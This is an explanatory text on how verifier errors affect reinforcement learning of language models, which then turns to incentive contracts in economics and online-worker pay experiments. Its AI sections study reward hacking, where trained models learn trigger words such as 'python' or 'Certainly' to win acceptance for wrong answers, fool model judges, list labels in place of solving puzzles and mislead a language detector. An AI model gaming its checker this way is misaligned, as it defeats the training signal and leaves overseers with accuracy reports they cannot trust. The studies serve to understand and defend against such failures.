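They tested partial credit on Qwen3-1.7B with prompts that imposed two constraints, such as starting the answer with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint the model met, and the other gave one point only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the stricter reward could teach it both. But in some cases where the constraints differed in difficulty, the model learned both quickly with partial credit and failed with the stricter reward. When the two were about equally easy,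 both rewards tended to work well. A designer therefore can't choose between the rewards from the starting success rates alone.

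## Random and exploitable verifier errors in language model training

A verifier that makes random errors might reject one right answer in five, whatever the answer looks like. These errors make the reward noisier, but right answers still earn more than wrong ones on average as long as J (one minus the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates) is above zero. An *exploitable error* is a wrong reward that depends on a feature the model can learn to produce, such as a certain word that makes the verifier accept any answer containing it. Such an error may be rare when training starts, but training can make it common, and the reward is then biased.

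### What random errors cost

If errors are random, a right answer earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − FN, and a wrong answer earns it with probability FP. The gap in expected reward is 1 − FN − FP, which is J. With a perfect verifier, the gap is 1. If one problem-solving method is right 10 percentage points more often than another, its expected reward is only 0.1 × J higher.

At equal variance, the number of samples needed to detect the gap therefore grows as 1/J², so a verifier with J = 0.6 needs 2.8 times as many as perfect checking. In the earlier example, telling a 60% success rate from a 50% one took 196 answers of each kind with perfect checking. It takes about 550 with a verifier that errs 20% of the time in both directions.

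The variance is rarely equal, because errors change how often the verifier gives a reward. The table shows the number of samples needed to detect a small improvement at J = 0.6, as a multiple of the number needed with a perfect verifier.

| Success rate | Both errors, 20% each | Only false positives, 40% | Only false negatives, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.9 | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
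| 90% | 5.9 | 1.7 | 7.7 |

False positives do the most harm when the model is usually wrong, because most of the rewards then go to wrong answers, while false negatives do the most harm when it is usually right.

### A learning equation with three regimes

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into an equation for how a model learns under group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Let p be the probability that the model answers a prompt wrongly, σ the standard deviation of the verifier's reward on that prompt, and η the learning rate. Then p changes at the rate

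−η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)².

GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so right answers get an average weight J/σ higher than wrong ones. This difference moves the log-odds of a wrong answer at a rate proportional to p(1 − p). A small change in the log-odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the factor appears twice in the rate at which p changes.

Since the other terms are never negative, the sign of J decides the direction:

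- If J is above zero, wrong answers become rarer and eventually disappear.
- If J is zero, the model drifts at random.
- If J is below zero, wrong answers take over.

When J is above zero, random errors slow learning without changing where it ends, as Rad and colleagues point out. They estimate that training takes about twice as many steps at J = 0.5. The factor is 1/J rather than 1/J² because the equation describes the average path of training. Moving the same distance on average takes 1/J times as many updates, while being equally sure of the direction takes 1/J² times as many samples.

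The result also assumes that training has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a fixed penalty, a lower J leaves the model with more wrong answers no matter how long training lasts, as in the earlier example. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that this also holds for standard GRPO.

Rad and colleagues tested the equation on Python programming. They trained Qwen2.5-3B for two passes over 10,239 problems, with eight answers per problem and no penalty. During training, they randomly flipped the unit tests' verdicts. Each result is an average of five runs, measured on 594 other problems. The model solved about 12.8% of these before training.

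| J | False positives | False negatives | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The direction of learning changed where the equation predicts. The noisy runs were still behind the clean one when training stopped after 1,410 updates, so it is unknown whether they would eventually have caught up.

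At J = 0.3, false positives harm training more than false negatives do. The equation predicts this through σ, which is 0.44 with 70% false positives and 0.19 with 70% false negatives when the model solves 13% of problems. Learning should therefore be more than twice as fast with the false negatives. Rad and colleagues instead attribute the difference to the late stage of training, when the share of wrong answers falls as 1/t² without false negatives and as 1/t with them. But those rates make false negatives the more harmful error late in training, and this model never reached that stage.

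The collapse at J = −0.1 was much faster than the equation implies. At the start, the model should have unlearned about an eighth as fast as it learned with J = 0.7, yet it lost nearly all its ability in the same number of updates. One possible reason is that answers over the length limit automatically earn zero. As the model gets worse, its answers may get longer, which would add false negatives and lower J further.

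### How much random error training tolerates

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and reversed the rewards for a random share of the questions, so that every right answer to those questions earned 0 and every wrong answer earned 1. With 40% of questions reversed (J = 0.2), accuracy on MATH500 peaked at 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without errors. With half reversed (J = 0), the model did not learn.

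The small loss looks less impressive beside another of their experiments. The model started at only about 5%. Rewarding it for using phrases typical of reasoning, without checking its answers, raised its score to a peak of 70.2% before its answers became too long to finish. Checking answers therefore added less than 6 points to the peak, and less than 2 of those points remained when the reward was reversed for 40% of questions. Peak scores are too rough for a precise estimate, but most of the gain evidently did not depend on knowing which answers were right.

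Other models tolerate fewer errors. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when rewards were reversed on only 30% of questions, although the equation predicts slower learning, not collapse, at J = 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute this to weaker reasoning ability, since the model also did poorly without reward errors. Their use of PPO may have contributed, because its baseline is a critic's prediction instead of the group's average. When the model gets every answer to a reversed question wrong, PPO reinforces all of them, while GRPO makes no update because the rewards are equal.

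Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 374 short programming problems and tested it on 90 others. The reward was the share of unit tests that a program passed. When they reversed the results for whole groups of answers, the average score late in training was within 1 point of the clean run at error rates up to 20%, 2 points lower at 30%, and substantially lower at 40%. The estimates of the small losses are imprecise. At a 20% error rate, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. They added no errors to another part of the reward, a penalty for failing to produce a code block, so the model could always learn the right format.

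Reversing the rewards for individual answers did more harm than reversing them for whole groups. At an error rate of 10%, reversing individual rewards lowered the best score by about 4 points for both Qwen3-8B and GLM4-9B, while reversing whole groups lowered it by 1 point or less. Most of these settings had only one or two runs. Lv and colleagues had assumed the opposite, that reversing individual rewards would only slow training.

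The way GRPO computes updates may explain why individual errors are worse than reversing all the rewards in a group. Reversing a whole group reverses its update exactly, so if this happens to 10% of groups, the average update is 80% of the correct one. A group in which every answer is right still produces no update, because its rewards remain equal. Individual errors break these ties, and GRPO then gives a wrongly rejected answer a large negative weight. Random acceptances likewise break ties on problems the model never solves. As the model improves, more groups contain only right answers, so more of each update is noise.

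In both studies the errors were drawn afresh or spread evenly over many questions, and neither used a penalty-heavy setup like that of El Mansouri and colleagues. They found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points when they left random errors uncorrected, and the model mattered as much as the error rate. With 30% false positives and 40% false negatives on the MATH benchmark, Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 points and Qwen3-4B lost 27.4. The study's fixed training budget, penalty and lack of clipping probably explain part of the losses, but not why two models of similar size differed so much.

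Verifier errors can also lower a model's accuracy outside the task it is trained on. Gupta and Joshi cite a case where training on uncorrected verdicts lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on a set of science questions from 73.9% to 43.9%.

### The dispute over random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards, even though a reward that ignores the answer has J = 0 and should teach the model nothing. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a more recent competition.

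Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token with a probability of 90% can rise by at most 11% before reaching 100%, so the limit never stops it from rising but does stop it from falling by more than 20%. Random updates therefore tend to strengthen what the model already does. For Qwen2.5-Math, that often means reasoning in the style of computer code, which works well on mathematics problems.

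*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the model had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that the model could not have memorized, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also found that Qwen2.5 models reconstruct older mathematics benchmarks well, but Llama 3 does not.

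A competing explanation is that strong models improve under random rewards regardless of model family. Its supporters calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a signal, and they find gains in models other than Qwen. The studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models, so Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

Clipping and memorization could both have contributed to the gain. Memorization would explain why the model was able to do better than it did at first, and clipping would explain how training on a random reward improved its performance. The reward contained no information about which answers were right, so the model must already have had the ability to answer correctly. The effect is not general among Qwen models, since Qwen2.5-3B gained only 0.6 points at J = 0 in the programming experiment above, which also used clipping.

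The dispute weakens the evidence that training tolerates noise. If a random reward can produce nearly three quarters of the gain from a perfect one, a high score after training with a noisy verifier doesn't show that the model learned from the verdicts. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical. To tell whether models learn from the verdicts, researchers need a comparison run with random rewards, models from several families, and test problems published after the models' training data was collected.

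### Errors a model can learn to exploit

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, started with a perfect checker for sums of decimal numbers and added one type of error at a time. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 20.6% of the problems and OLMo3-7B solved 16.2%. The table shows the percentages after training.

| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
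| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly caused small losses. The largest loss occurred when the checker rejected half of OLMo's right answers, as one would expect for a model that is usually right by the end of training. For Qwen, false positives caused slightly larger losses than false negatives.

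The exploitable errors did far more damage, which J does not explain. The checker that looked for "python" never rejected a right answer, so its J was one minus its false-positive rate and could not fall below zero. Rad and colleagues' equation therefore rules out a collapse, but it assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted. Here an answer with the trigger always earned 1, while an honest attempt by the untrained Qwen model earned 0.2 on average. As the model learned to use the trigger, the false-positive rate rose towards 1. J then fell to zero, and because all answers earned the same reward, training could not correct the model.

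The effect on accuracy depended on what else the model did when it used the trigger. With "Certainly", it opened with the word and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly, so accuracy only plateaued. With "python", it wrote something that looked like a program and made up the output instead of doing the calculation, so accuracy collapsed.

To predict the outcome, Egashira and colleagues calculated each trigger's *conditional advantage*. They scored the untrained model's answers with the perfect checker, measured how many standard deviations each score was above or below the average for its question, and averaged the results over the answers that contained the trigger. A positive value means answers with the trigger are right more often than others. They then trained OLMo 51 times, using a different three-word phrase as the trigger each time. Four of these runs illustrate the pattern.

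| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Frequency before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |

Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. In the first row, the model ended up repeating the instructions instead of answering. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear, because honest answers improved before the model discovered the trigger. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau whether they were frequent or rare, since the model learned them along with correct reasoning.

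The error rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of final accuracy. With "reason step by" as the trigger, J was about 0.85 before training, and accuracy ended at 2%. With random false positives at a rate of 50%, J was only 0.5, but OLMo reached 87.4% accuracy. In another test, a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but training with it produced worse models.

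Making an exploitable error less reliable can restore the correct incentive. If a "python" answer is always wrong but the checker accepts it 50% of the time, it earns 0.5 on average, while a model that calculates well can earn more than 0.8. At 50%, the model did not exploit the error and learned almost as well as with the perfect checker. At 80%, training was much slower, and Qwen began to collapse before it partly recovered. A trigger such as "Certainly" is different because the model can combine it with a right answer. If every answer contains it and the checker accepts wrong ones half the time, J is 0.5, so the model still has a reason to calculate correctly.

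Consistent false negatives were usually less harmful, because the model could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repeated words that misled the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, though with a delay. But a model can't avoid false negatives that cover a whole subject, so it learns nothing from questions on that subject.

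The pattern of delay, plateau and collapse held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model, but it depends on what the model already tends to write. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never produced the word "python" during training, so the error did not harm it.

### Failures with model judges

The errors in these experiments were artificial, but language models that serve as judges have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which 94% of a model's outputs became the same short opening phrase, which the judge accepted as an answer. With another judge, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics collapsed within about 170 updates, mostly into empty answers. Whether a run failed depended on whether the model happened to find the judge's weakness.

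A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers does not reveal whether a model trained with it will learn to fool it. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a judge that classified answers more accurately than a rule-based checker, but the model they trained with it learned to fool it. In the programming experiments of Plesner and colleagues, training with a 30-billion-parameter judge gave a best score of 0.871, close to the 0.900 from running the tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's own ratings kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of right answers, but the smaller one also accepted more wrong ones. These results don't isolate the cause, because they come from single runs and each judge rated only the answers of the model trained with it.

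Retraining a judge on the tricks that a model has found can help. In one case it eliminated all eight collapses seen across two datasets and cut average false positives per run from 655 to 42. But a new search found other inputs that the retrained judge accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

Some consistent false positives are hard to exploit. Weak unit tests for short Python programs raised the reward during training by 8.4 points without affecting accuracy on other problems, and the errors did not become more common over 800 updates. From their 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a model can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs. This fits the evidence above but is not entirely independent of it, because they took the distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues.

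### Choosing between a rule and a judge

Rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting right answers. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the answers these checkers accept are right, but that the checkers reject 7% to 14% of right answers on average. On general science questions, where the same answer can take many forms, they reject 42% to 65% of right answers. Model judges mostly err by accepting wrong answers.

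Choosing between a rule and a judge therefore means choosing between kinds of error as well as error rates. A rule that rejects unusual formats slows learning or teaches the model to use the accepted format. A judge with the same J might do no more harm, but it might also have a weakness that ruins the model, so the rule is safer when J is similar.

A common compromise is to apply the rule first and ask a judge to recheck the answers it rejects. If the rule has no false positives and the two make independent errors, this changes J by

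rule's FN × (1 − judge's FN) − judge's FP.

With the error rates given earlier for a mathematics checker and a model judge, rechecking lowers J from 0.90 to 0.65. It would raise J only if the judge accepted fewer than about 9% of wrong answers, and this judge accepts about a third. If the checker missed half of all right answers, as it might in general science, that limit would rise to 42%, and the same judge would help a little.

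The measured gains from rechecking are small. A 1.5-billion-parameter judge that rechecked rejected answers added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer, but its false-positive rate is unreported. Another combination added 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. Replacing a rule-based checker with a much more accurate trained verifier added only 0.8 points.

The usual division between rules and judges has exceptions, so a designer should measure both error rates. AceMath-7B-RM, one of the reward models that El Mansouri and colleagues used as verifiers, accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones. Conversely, a rule-based verifier can be exploited if it checks only part of what the designer wants. A checker for a set of logic puzzles tested only whether a proposed rule gave the right labels for the examples. One model learned to list the labels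 instead of finding a rule, and it did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles.

Open-ended tasks may have no usable rule, but a designer may be able to use a trusted verifier for some updates. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty checkers with the perfect one. Using the perfect checker for one update in ten turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse took one update in two. In most cases the models kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers. The faulty checker then accepted everything and had no further effect on training, so the models learned only from the updates with the perfect checker.

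## Choosing between a noisy measure and a distorted one in employment contracts

Suppose a company wants its sales representatives to win new business and look after existing customers. It could pay them according to the profit from their accounts, which reflects both tasks but also depends on how well the customers' own businesses are doing. Or it could pay them for each contract they sign, which is easy to count exactly but leaves out customer care. This mismatch between what a performance measure rewards and what the employer values is called *distortion*.

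Economists have a model that measures noise and distortion on the same scale. Its framework comes from Holmström and Milgrom (1991), *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, where a worker divides effort among several tasks and pay rises linearly with measured performance. Feltham and Xie solved the version used here in 1994, and Baker later described distortion as an angle. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, splits the result into separate factors for distortion and noise.

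### Deriving the best share

The worker chooses an effort for each task, written as a list a = (a₁, a₂, …). The employer gains f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + …. The performance measure is g·a plus noise with variance σ². Effort costs the worker |a|²/2, where |a|² is the sum of the squared efforts. Pay is a fixed salary plus α times the measure.

One more unit of effort on task i raises expected pay by αgᵢ and costs the worker aᵢ at the margin, so the worker chooses a = αg. At a given share, noise has no effect on effort. It matters because a risk-averse worker values the pay at ½rα²σ² less than its average, as in Holmström's lecture, and the employer has to make up the difference in salary. After the costs of effort and risk, the two of them have a surplus of

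α(f·g) − ½α²(|g|² + rσ²)

to divide. This is largest when

α = (f·g) / (|g|² + rσ²),

and the surplus is then ½(f·g)² / (|g|² + rσ²).

If the employer could dictate effort directly, the best choice would be a = f, with a surplus of ½|f|². Let θ be the angle between f and g, so that f·g = |f||g|cos θ. The surplus with the best share is then

½|f|² × cos²θ × 1/(1 + rσ²/|g|²).

An undistorted measure weights the tasks in the same proportions as the employer does, so θ is zero and only noise reduces the surplus. For a noise-free measure, only the angle reduces it. Because 1/cos²θ equals 1 + tan²θ, a noise-free measure at angle θ beats an undistorted noisy one of the same length |g| exactly when

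tan²θ < rσ²/|g|².

### An example on each side of the line

Suppose a unit of the representative's effort is worth $4,000 to the company when spent on sales and $3,000 when spent on customer care. Profit gives effort the same weights, plus noise. The contract count credits $5,000 per unit of sales effort and nothing for care. In thousands of dollars, the weights are (4, 3) and (5, 0), and both have length 5. The cosine of the angle θ between them is 20/25 = 0.8, so tan²θ is 0.5625. If r is 0.001 per dollar, as in the earlier example, the two measures are equally good when the noise in profit has a standard deviation of $3,750.

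| Basis of pay | Share | Effort on sales | Effort on care | Value of work | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit, σ = $2,500 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 2.4 | $20,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Profit, σ = $5,000 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | $12,500 | $3,125 | $3,125 | $6,250 |
| Contract count, no noise | 0.8 | 4.0 | 0 | $16,000 | $8,000 | $0 | $8,000 |

When profit is fairly steady, paying the representative a share of it is better than paying for contracts, because the representative then looks after customers too. When profit is noisier, the company can afford to offer only a share of 0.5, and the representative puts less effort into every part of the job. Paying for contracts is then better, even though the representative doesn't look after customers.

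The inequality has the same form as the squared-error crossover in the first section, with tan θ in place of the bias and r in place of 1/n. As in that section, more data favors the noisy but correct measure. If the company could average two independent readings of profit from the same work, the noise variance would halve. At σ = $5,000, the surplus from paying on profit would then rise to about $8,300, slightly more than the surplus from paying on contracts.

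The company can do better still by paying on both measures, which Feltham and Xie's model allows. The best combination yields a surplus of about $9,200 when σ is $5,000 and $10,700 when it is $2,500. In the noisier case, the representative receives only about a quarter of measured profit, which is enough to motivate some customer care, while the contract count provides most of the incentive to sell without adding risk. An employer therefore has to choose between the measures only if it can't use both.

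### What the inequality assumes

If the worker is risk-neutral, r is zero and the undistorted measure is always better, however noisy it is. The worker in this model already knows how effort affects pay. When workers have to learn this from a few pay cheques that also depend on luck, the inequality may understate the advantage of a steadier measure.

The assumption that pay is linear is another simplification. Schnedler (2006) points out in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics and the Trade-Off* that the best scheme is nonlinear even for a single task, although linear pay can be optimal under extra assumptions about the timing of decisions.

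The employer must also know the angle. If the company in the example mistakes the contract count for an undistorted measure, it will pay a share of 1 instead of 0.8, and the surplus will fall from $8,000 to $7,500. The mistake costs more at larger angles. For a noise-free measure of the same length as f, a share of 1 makes the surplus negative once the angle exceeds 60 degrees, so a fixed salary would be better.

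### Tasks that compete or differ in difficulty

In the example, rewarding sales takes nothing away from customer care, because the representative would do neither without incentive pay. Holmström and Milgrom consider workers who would do some work for a fixed salary and for whom the burden of work depends on the total attention they give to all their tasks. Rewarding one task then draws attention away from the others. In their example, critics say that paying teachers according to students' test scores would lead them to neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills. Holmström and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage can be best even when a good measure of some of the work exists and workers respond strongly to incentive pay. They also find that the case for rewarding the measurable task is weaker when the competing tasks are harder to measure.

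They suggest dividing the work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. The employer can then offer the first person strong incentives without the other tasks being neglected. If one manager has to do everything, *Misaligned agents* (Chaigneau, 2026) shows that a firm can benefit from hiring someone who cares more about the poorly measured part of the job. The firm can then reward the well-measured part strongly.

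The inequality also relies on every task being equally costly to the worker and on effort in one task not affecting the cost of another. Schnedler compares measures with the same ratio |g|²/σ² and proves that, unless both conditions hold, the undistorted measure is not always the best. The best measure gives extra weight to tasks that are less costly to the worker, because the worker puts more effort into them for the same risk. Suppose one task is worth nine times as much to the employer as another, but its marginal cost rises ten times as fast. If r equals |g|²/σ², Schnedler's formula gives the more valuable task only about 1.6 times the weight of the other. To calculate these weights, the employer has to know the worker's costs, which the worker may have reason to misrepresent.

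Budde gives an example in which a distorted measure yields a higher surplus than an undistorted one, even though its |g|²/σ² is no higher. Only one of two tasks has value, but working on either makes the other easier. The undistorted measure counts only the valuable task and has a noise variance of 1, while the distorted one counts both tasks equally and has a variance of 2. The distorted measure does better when r is above 2. Because the tasks help each other, rewarding both changes the worker's effort more for a given amount of risk, and effort on the worthless task is partly useful because it makes the valuable one easier.

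### Whether firms offer weaker incentives in riskier jobs

The formula for the best share predicts that employers will offer weaker incentives when performance is noisier. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2002) reviews studies that tested this prediction. The table counts the statistically significant results in each direction. In the franchising studies, a company offers a stronger incentive when it sells someone the right to run an outlet and keep most of the profit, instead of employing a manager.

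| Setting | Weaker incentives with more risk | Stronger incentives with more risk | No significant link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Sharecroppers | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Franchising | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Prendergast attributes the positive links to the decisions that employers leave to their workers. In one example, a construction company knows how to do business in Canada, so it tells its manager there what to do, checks that the work gets done and pays a salary. It knows much less about Armenia, so it lets the manager there decide and ties pay to the project's profit, which keeps the manager from just choosing the most enjoyable activities.

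In a simple version of this model, a worker can choose between two activities. The returns on each vary independently with standard deviation σ, and only the worker sees them in advance. Choosing the better activity gains 0.56σ on average. Delegating the choice and paying for results is worthwhile once σ exceeds about $1,770, if measuring results costs $1,000 more than monitoring effort and the worker has only a very slight preference between the activities. With three activities, the worker's knowledge is worth more, so the threshold falls to about $1,180. The model leaves out the usual cost of risk because it assumes everyone is risk-neutral.

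The studies in the table mostly measure risk by how much returns or profits vary. This combines measurement noise, which makes incentive pay more expensive, with uncertainty about what the worker should do, which makes incentive pay more useful. The lack of a negative link between risk and incentive pay therefore doesn't show that workers are indifferent to risk, and Prendergast accepts that risk has a cost. Ackerberg and Botticini's study of sharecropping also supports the view that risk matters to workers. After accounting for which farmers end up with which landowners, they found that wealthier farmers, who can better afford a bad harvest, were more likely to rent land and keep the whole crop.

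Greater uncertainty can still lead to less performance pay if it also makes the performance measure easier to manipulate. If a manager in Armenia can disguise a failing project more easily than a manager in Canada, paying on reported profit becomes less attractive in Armenia. Prendergast therefore expects performance pay to increase with uncertainty mainly where output is easy to measure, as in farming and franchising. This fits the mixed results for executives.

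Corgnet and Hernán-González's *Revisiting the Trade-off Between Risk and Incentives* reports a laboratory experiment that varied noise while holding the job fixed. When output was noisier, people acting as employers raised fixed pay and lowered performance pay, as the model predicts. But the workers produced substantially more than in the less noisy setting, despite their weaker incentives. The model may therefore predict how employers set pay better than it predicts how noise affects work.

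### When a more precise measure weakens effort

Most workers can't receive negative pay. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2018), in *Does improved information improve incentives?*, study a risk-neutral worker with this protection. Under their assumptions, the best contract pays nothing up to a threshold and then gives the worker every dollar of output above it, much like a stock option. Extra effort earns the worker something only if output is above the threshold, so its marginal reward is the probability that output exceeds the threshold.

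If the bonus threshold is above expected output, the worker needs luck to reach it. A more precise measure makes that luck less likely, so the worker has less reason to try. If the threshold is below expected output, the worker misses the bonus only through bad luck, and a more precise measure strengthens the incentive.

One of their examples has a simple solution. Suppose effort adds e dollars to output and costs the worker e²/1,000 dollars, and noise is equally likely to take any value between −$1,000 and $1,000. The employer's profit is output minus pay.

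| Noise | Threshold | Output added by effort | Chance of a bonus | Employer's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 either way | $625 (best) | $125 | 25% | $62.50 |
| Up to $800 either way | $625 (unchanged) | $80 | 16% | $59 |
| Up to $800 either way | $456 (best) | $156 | 31% | $78 |

If the employer keeps the old threshold, the more precise measure cuts effort by more than a third and leaves the employer slightly worse off. If the employer lowers the threshold, effort and the employer's payoff both end up higher than under the noisier measure. Chaigneau and colleagues prove that greater precision can never hurt an employer who adjusts the contract optimally, because the employer could always add noise back if it were useful.

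This effect doesn't occur in the linear model, where noise doesn't change effort at a given share. An employer who replaces a noisy measure with a steadier one therefore has to reconsider any bonus threshold, even if the new measure is undistorted. Chaigneau and colleagues find the same pattern when the worker is risk-averse rather than risk-neutral, as long as pay can't fall below zero.

### Uncertainty about what will count

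Noise can also reduce the harm from distortion if it makes workers unsure which part of their work will earn the reward. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they didn't know which parts the examination would cover. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work out when this kind of uncertainty improves incentive pay.

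In Ederer and colleagues' model, a worker does two tasks, one easier for them than the other, and the employer wants balanced effort on both. If the employer announces equal pay for both, the worker does only the easier one. Paying more for the harder task would correct this, but the employer doesn't know which task that is. Offering a choice of contracts doesn't solve the problem, because the contract that pays more for one task is most attractive to workers who find that task easy. They prove that no choice of announced linear contracts can get both types of worker to do both tasks.

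The employer can announce that a coin flip after the work is done will decide which task to pay for. A risk-averse worker then does some of each to avoid being paid nothing. The table applies the formulas to a worker whose effort cost is 1.2 times as high for one task as for the other. The total effort cost is the same in every row.

| Pay per unit of effort | Worker's risk aversion r | Effort on cheaper task | Effort on costlier task |
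|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 for each task | Any | 0.45 | 0 |
| 1 for one task, chosen by coin flip | 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 1 for one task, chosen by coin flip | 4 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The improvement comes entirely from the worker's dislike of risk, which leads them to hedge by doing both tasks. A risk-neutral worker would treat the coin flip as paying 0.5 per unit for either task and do only the easier one, so the average reward is still biased. Agents that maximize average reward, such as the learners in earlier sections, would not hedge either.

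Hedging also reduces the worker's cost of bearing the coin flip's risk to only about 0.004 at r = 1, compared with 0.10 for the cost of effort. Ordinary measurement error costs more. Because pay depends on one task at a higher rate, errors in the two measures no longer partly cancel. If these errors are independent and equally large, the worker's cost of bearing them is 2.4 times what it would be at a rate of 0.45 for each task.

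Ederer and colleagues prove that some announced contract beats the coin flip if the employer knows which task the worker finds easier, if the worker isn't risk-averse enough to do both, or if the employer cares too little about balance between the tasks. The coin flip does best when the worker only slightly prefers one task, or when the worker is very risk-averse and measurement error is small. They require the final pay formula to be linear. Without that restriction, a contract with no lottery could give the worker the same incentives at lower cost, but it would be complicated to describe and hard to understand.

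People exploit published formulas. American law schools have cut full-time enrolment to raise the median test scores used in a national ranking, and have created jobs for their own graduates to improve employment figures. In England, Bevan and Hood proposed making assessments of health service organizations less predictable after finding that the organizations manipulated published performance indicators. Ederer and colleagues use these cases to motivate their model but do not test whether unpredictable weights reduced the manipulation.

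## How paid online workers respond to noisy pay

Researchers can study how people respond to noisy pay by hiring them for short online tasks and changing only the payment rule. Many use Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people earn small sums for jobs such as labelling images to train AI models. These experiments test whether workers understand how their pay depends on what they do, and whether they respond to their average pay after allowing for risk. Contract theory mostly assumes both.

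### Certain and risky pay with the same average

In *What Motivates Effort?*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) paid 9,861 workers on Mechanical Turk $1 each to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, with a point for each pair of presses. They randomly assigned the workers to 18 groups of about 550, each with a different incentive. Three groups had the same expected bonus of 1 cent per 100 points, or about 20 cents for a typical score. The first was certain to receive it, the second had a 50% chance of 2 cents per 100 points, and the third had a 1% chance of $1 per 100 points. Each worker had one draw, so most people in the third group got no bonus and about one in a hundred got around $19.

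The table also shows the predictions of 208 academic experts, most of them in behavioural fields. When they made them, the experts knew the results for no bonus and for guaranteed bonuses of 1 and 10 cents.

| Bonus per 100 points | Standard deviation relative to average bonus | Average score | Experts' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,521 | – |
| 0.1 cents, certain | 0 | 1,883 | 1,657 |
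| 1% chance of $1 | 9.9 | 1,896 | 1,967 |
| 50% chance of 2 cents | 1 | 1,977 | 1,941 |
| 1 cent, certain | 0 | 2,029 | – |
| 4 cents, certain | 0 | 2,132 | 2,057 |
| 10 cents, certain | 0 | 2,175 | – |

The certain bonus of 1 cent raised the average score by 508 points. The 50% chance of a bonus produced 90% of this gain, a shortfall small enough to be random variation. The 1% chance produced 74% of it, a shortfall of more than three standard errors.

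The 74% overstates how well the lottery worked, because the size of the bonus had little effect on effort in this task. A tenfold increase, from 1 cent to 10, raised the average score by only 7%. A better comparison is with the certain bonus of 0.1 cents, which workers received as 1 cent per 1,000 points. The two groups' scores differed by only 13 points, so the lottery motivated people about as well as a certain payment with a tenth of its expected value. DellaVigna and Pope's model of effort gives a slightly higher value for the lottery. If workers value money in proportion to its amount, they behaved as if the 1% chance were about 0.2%.

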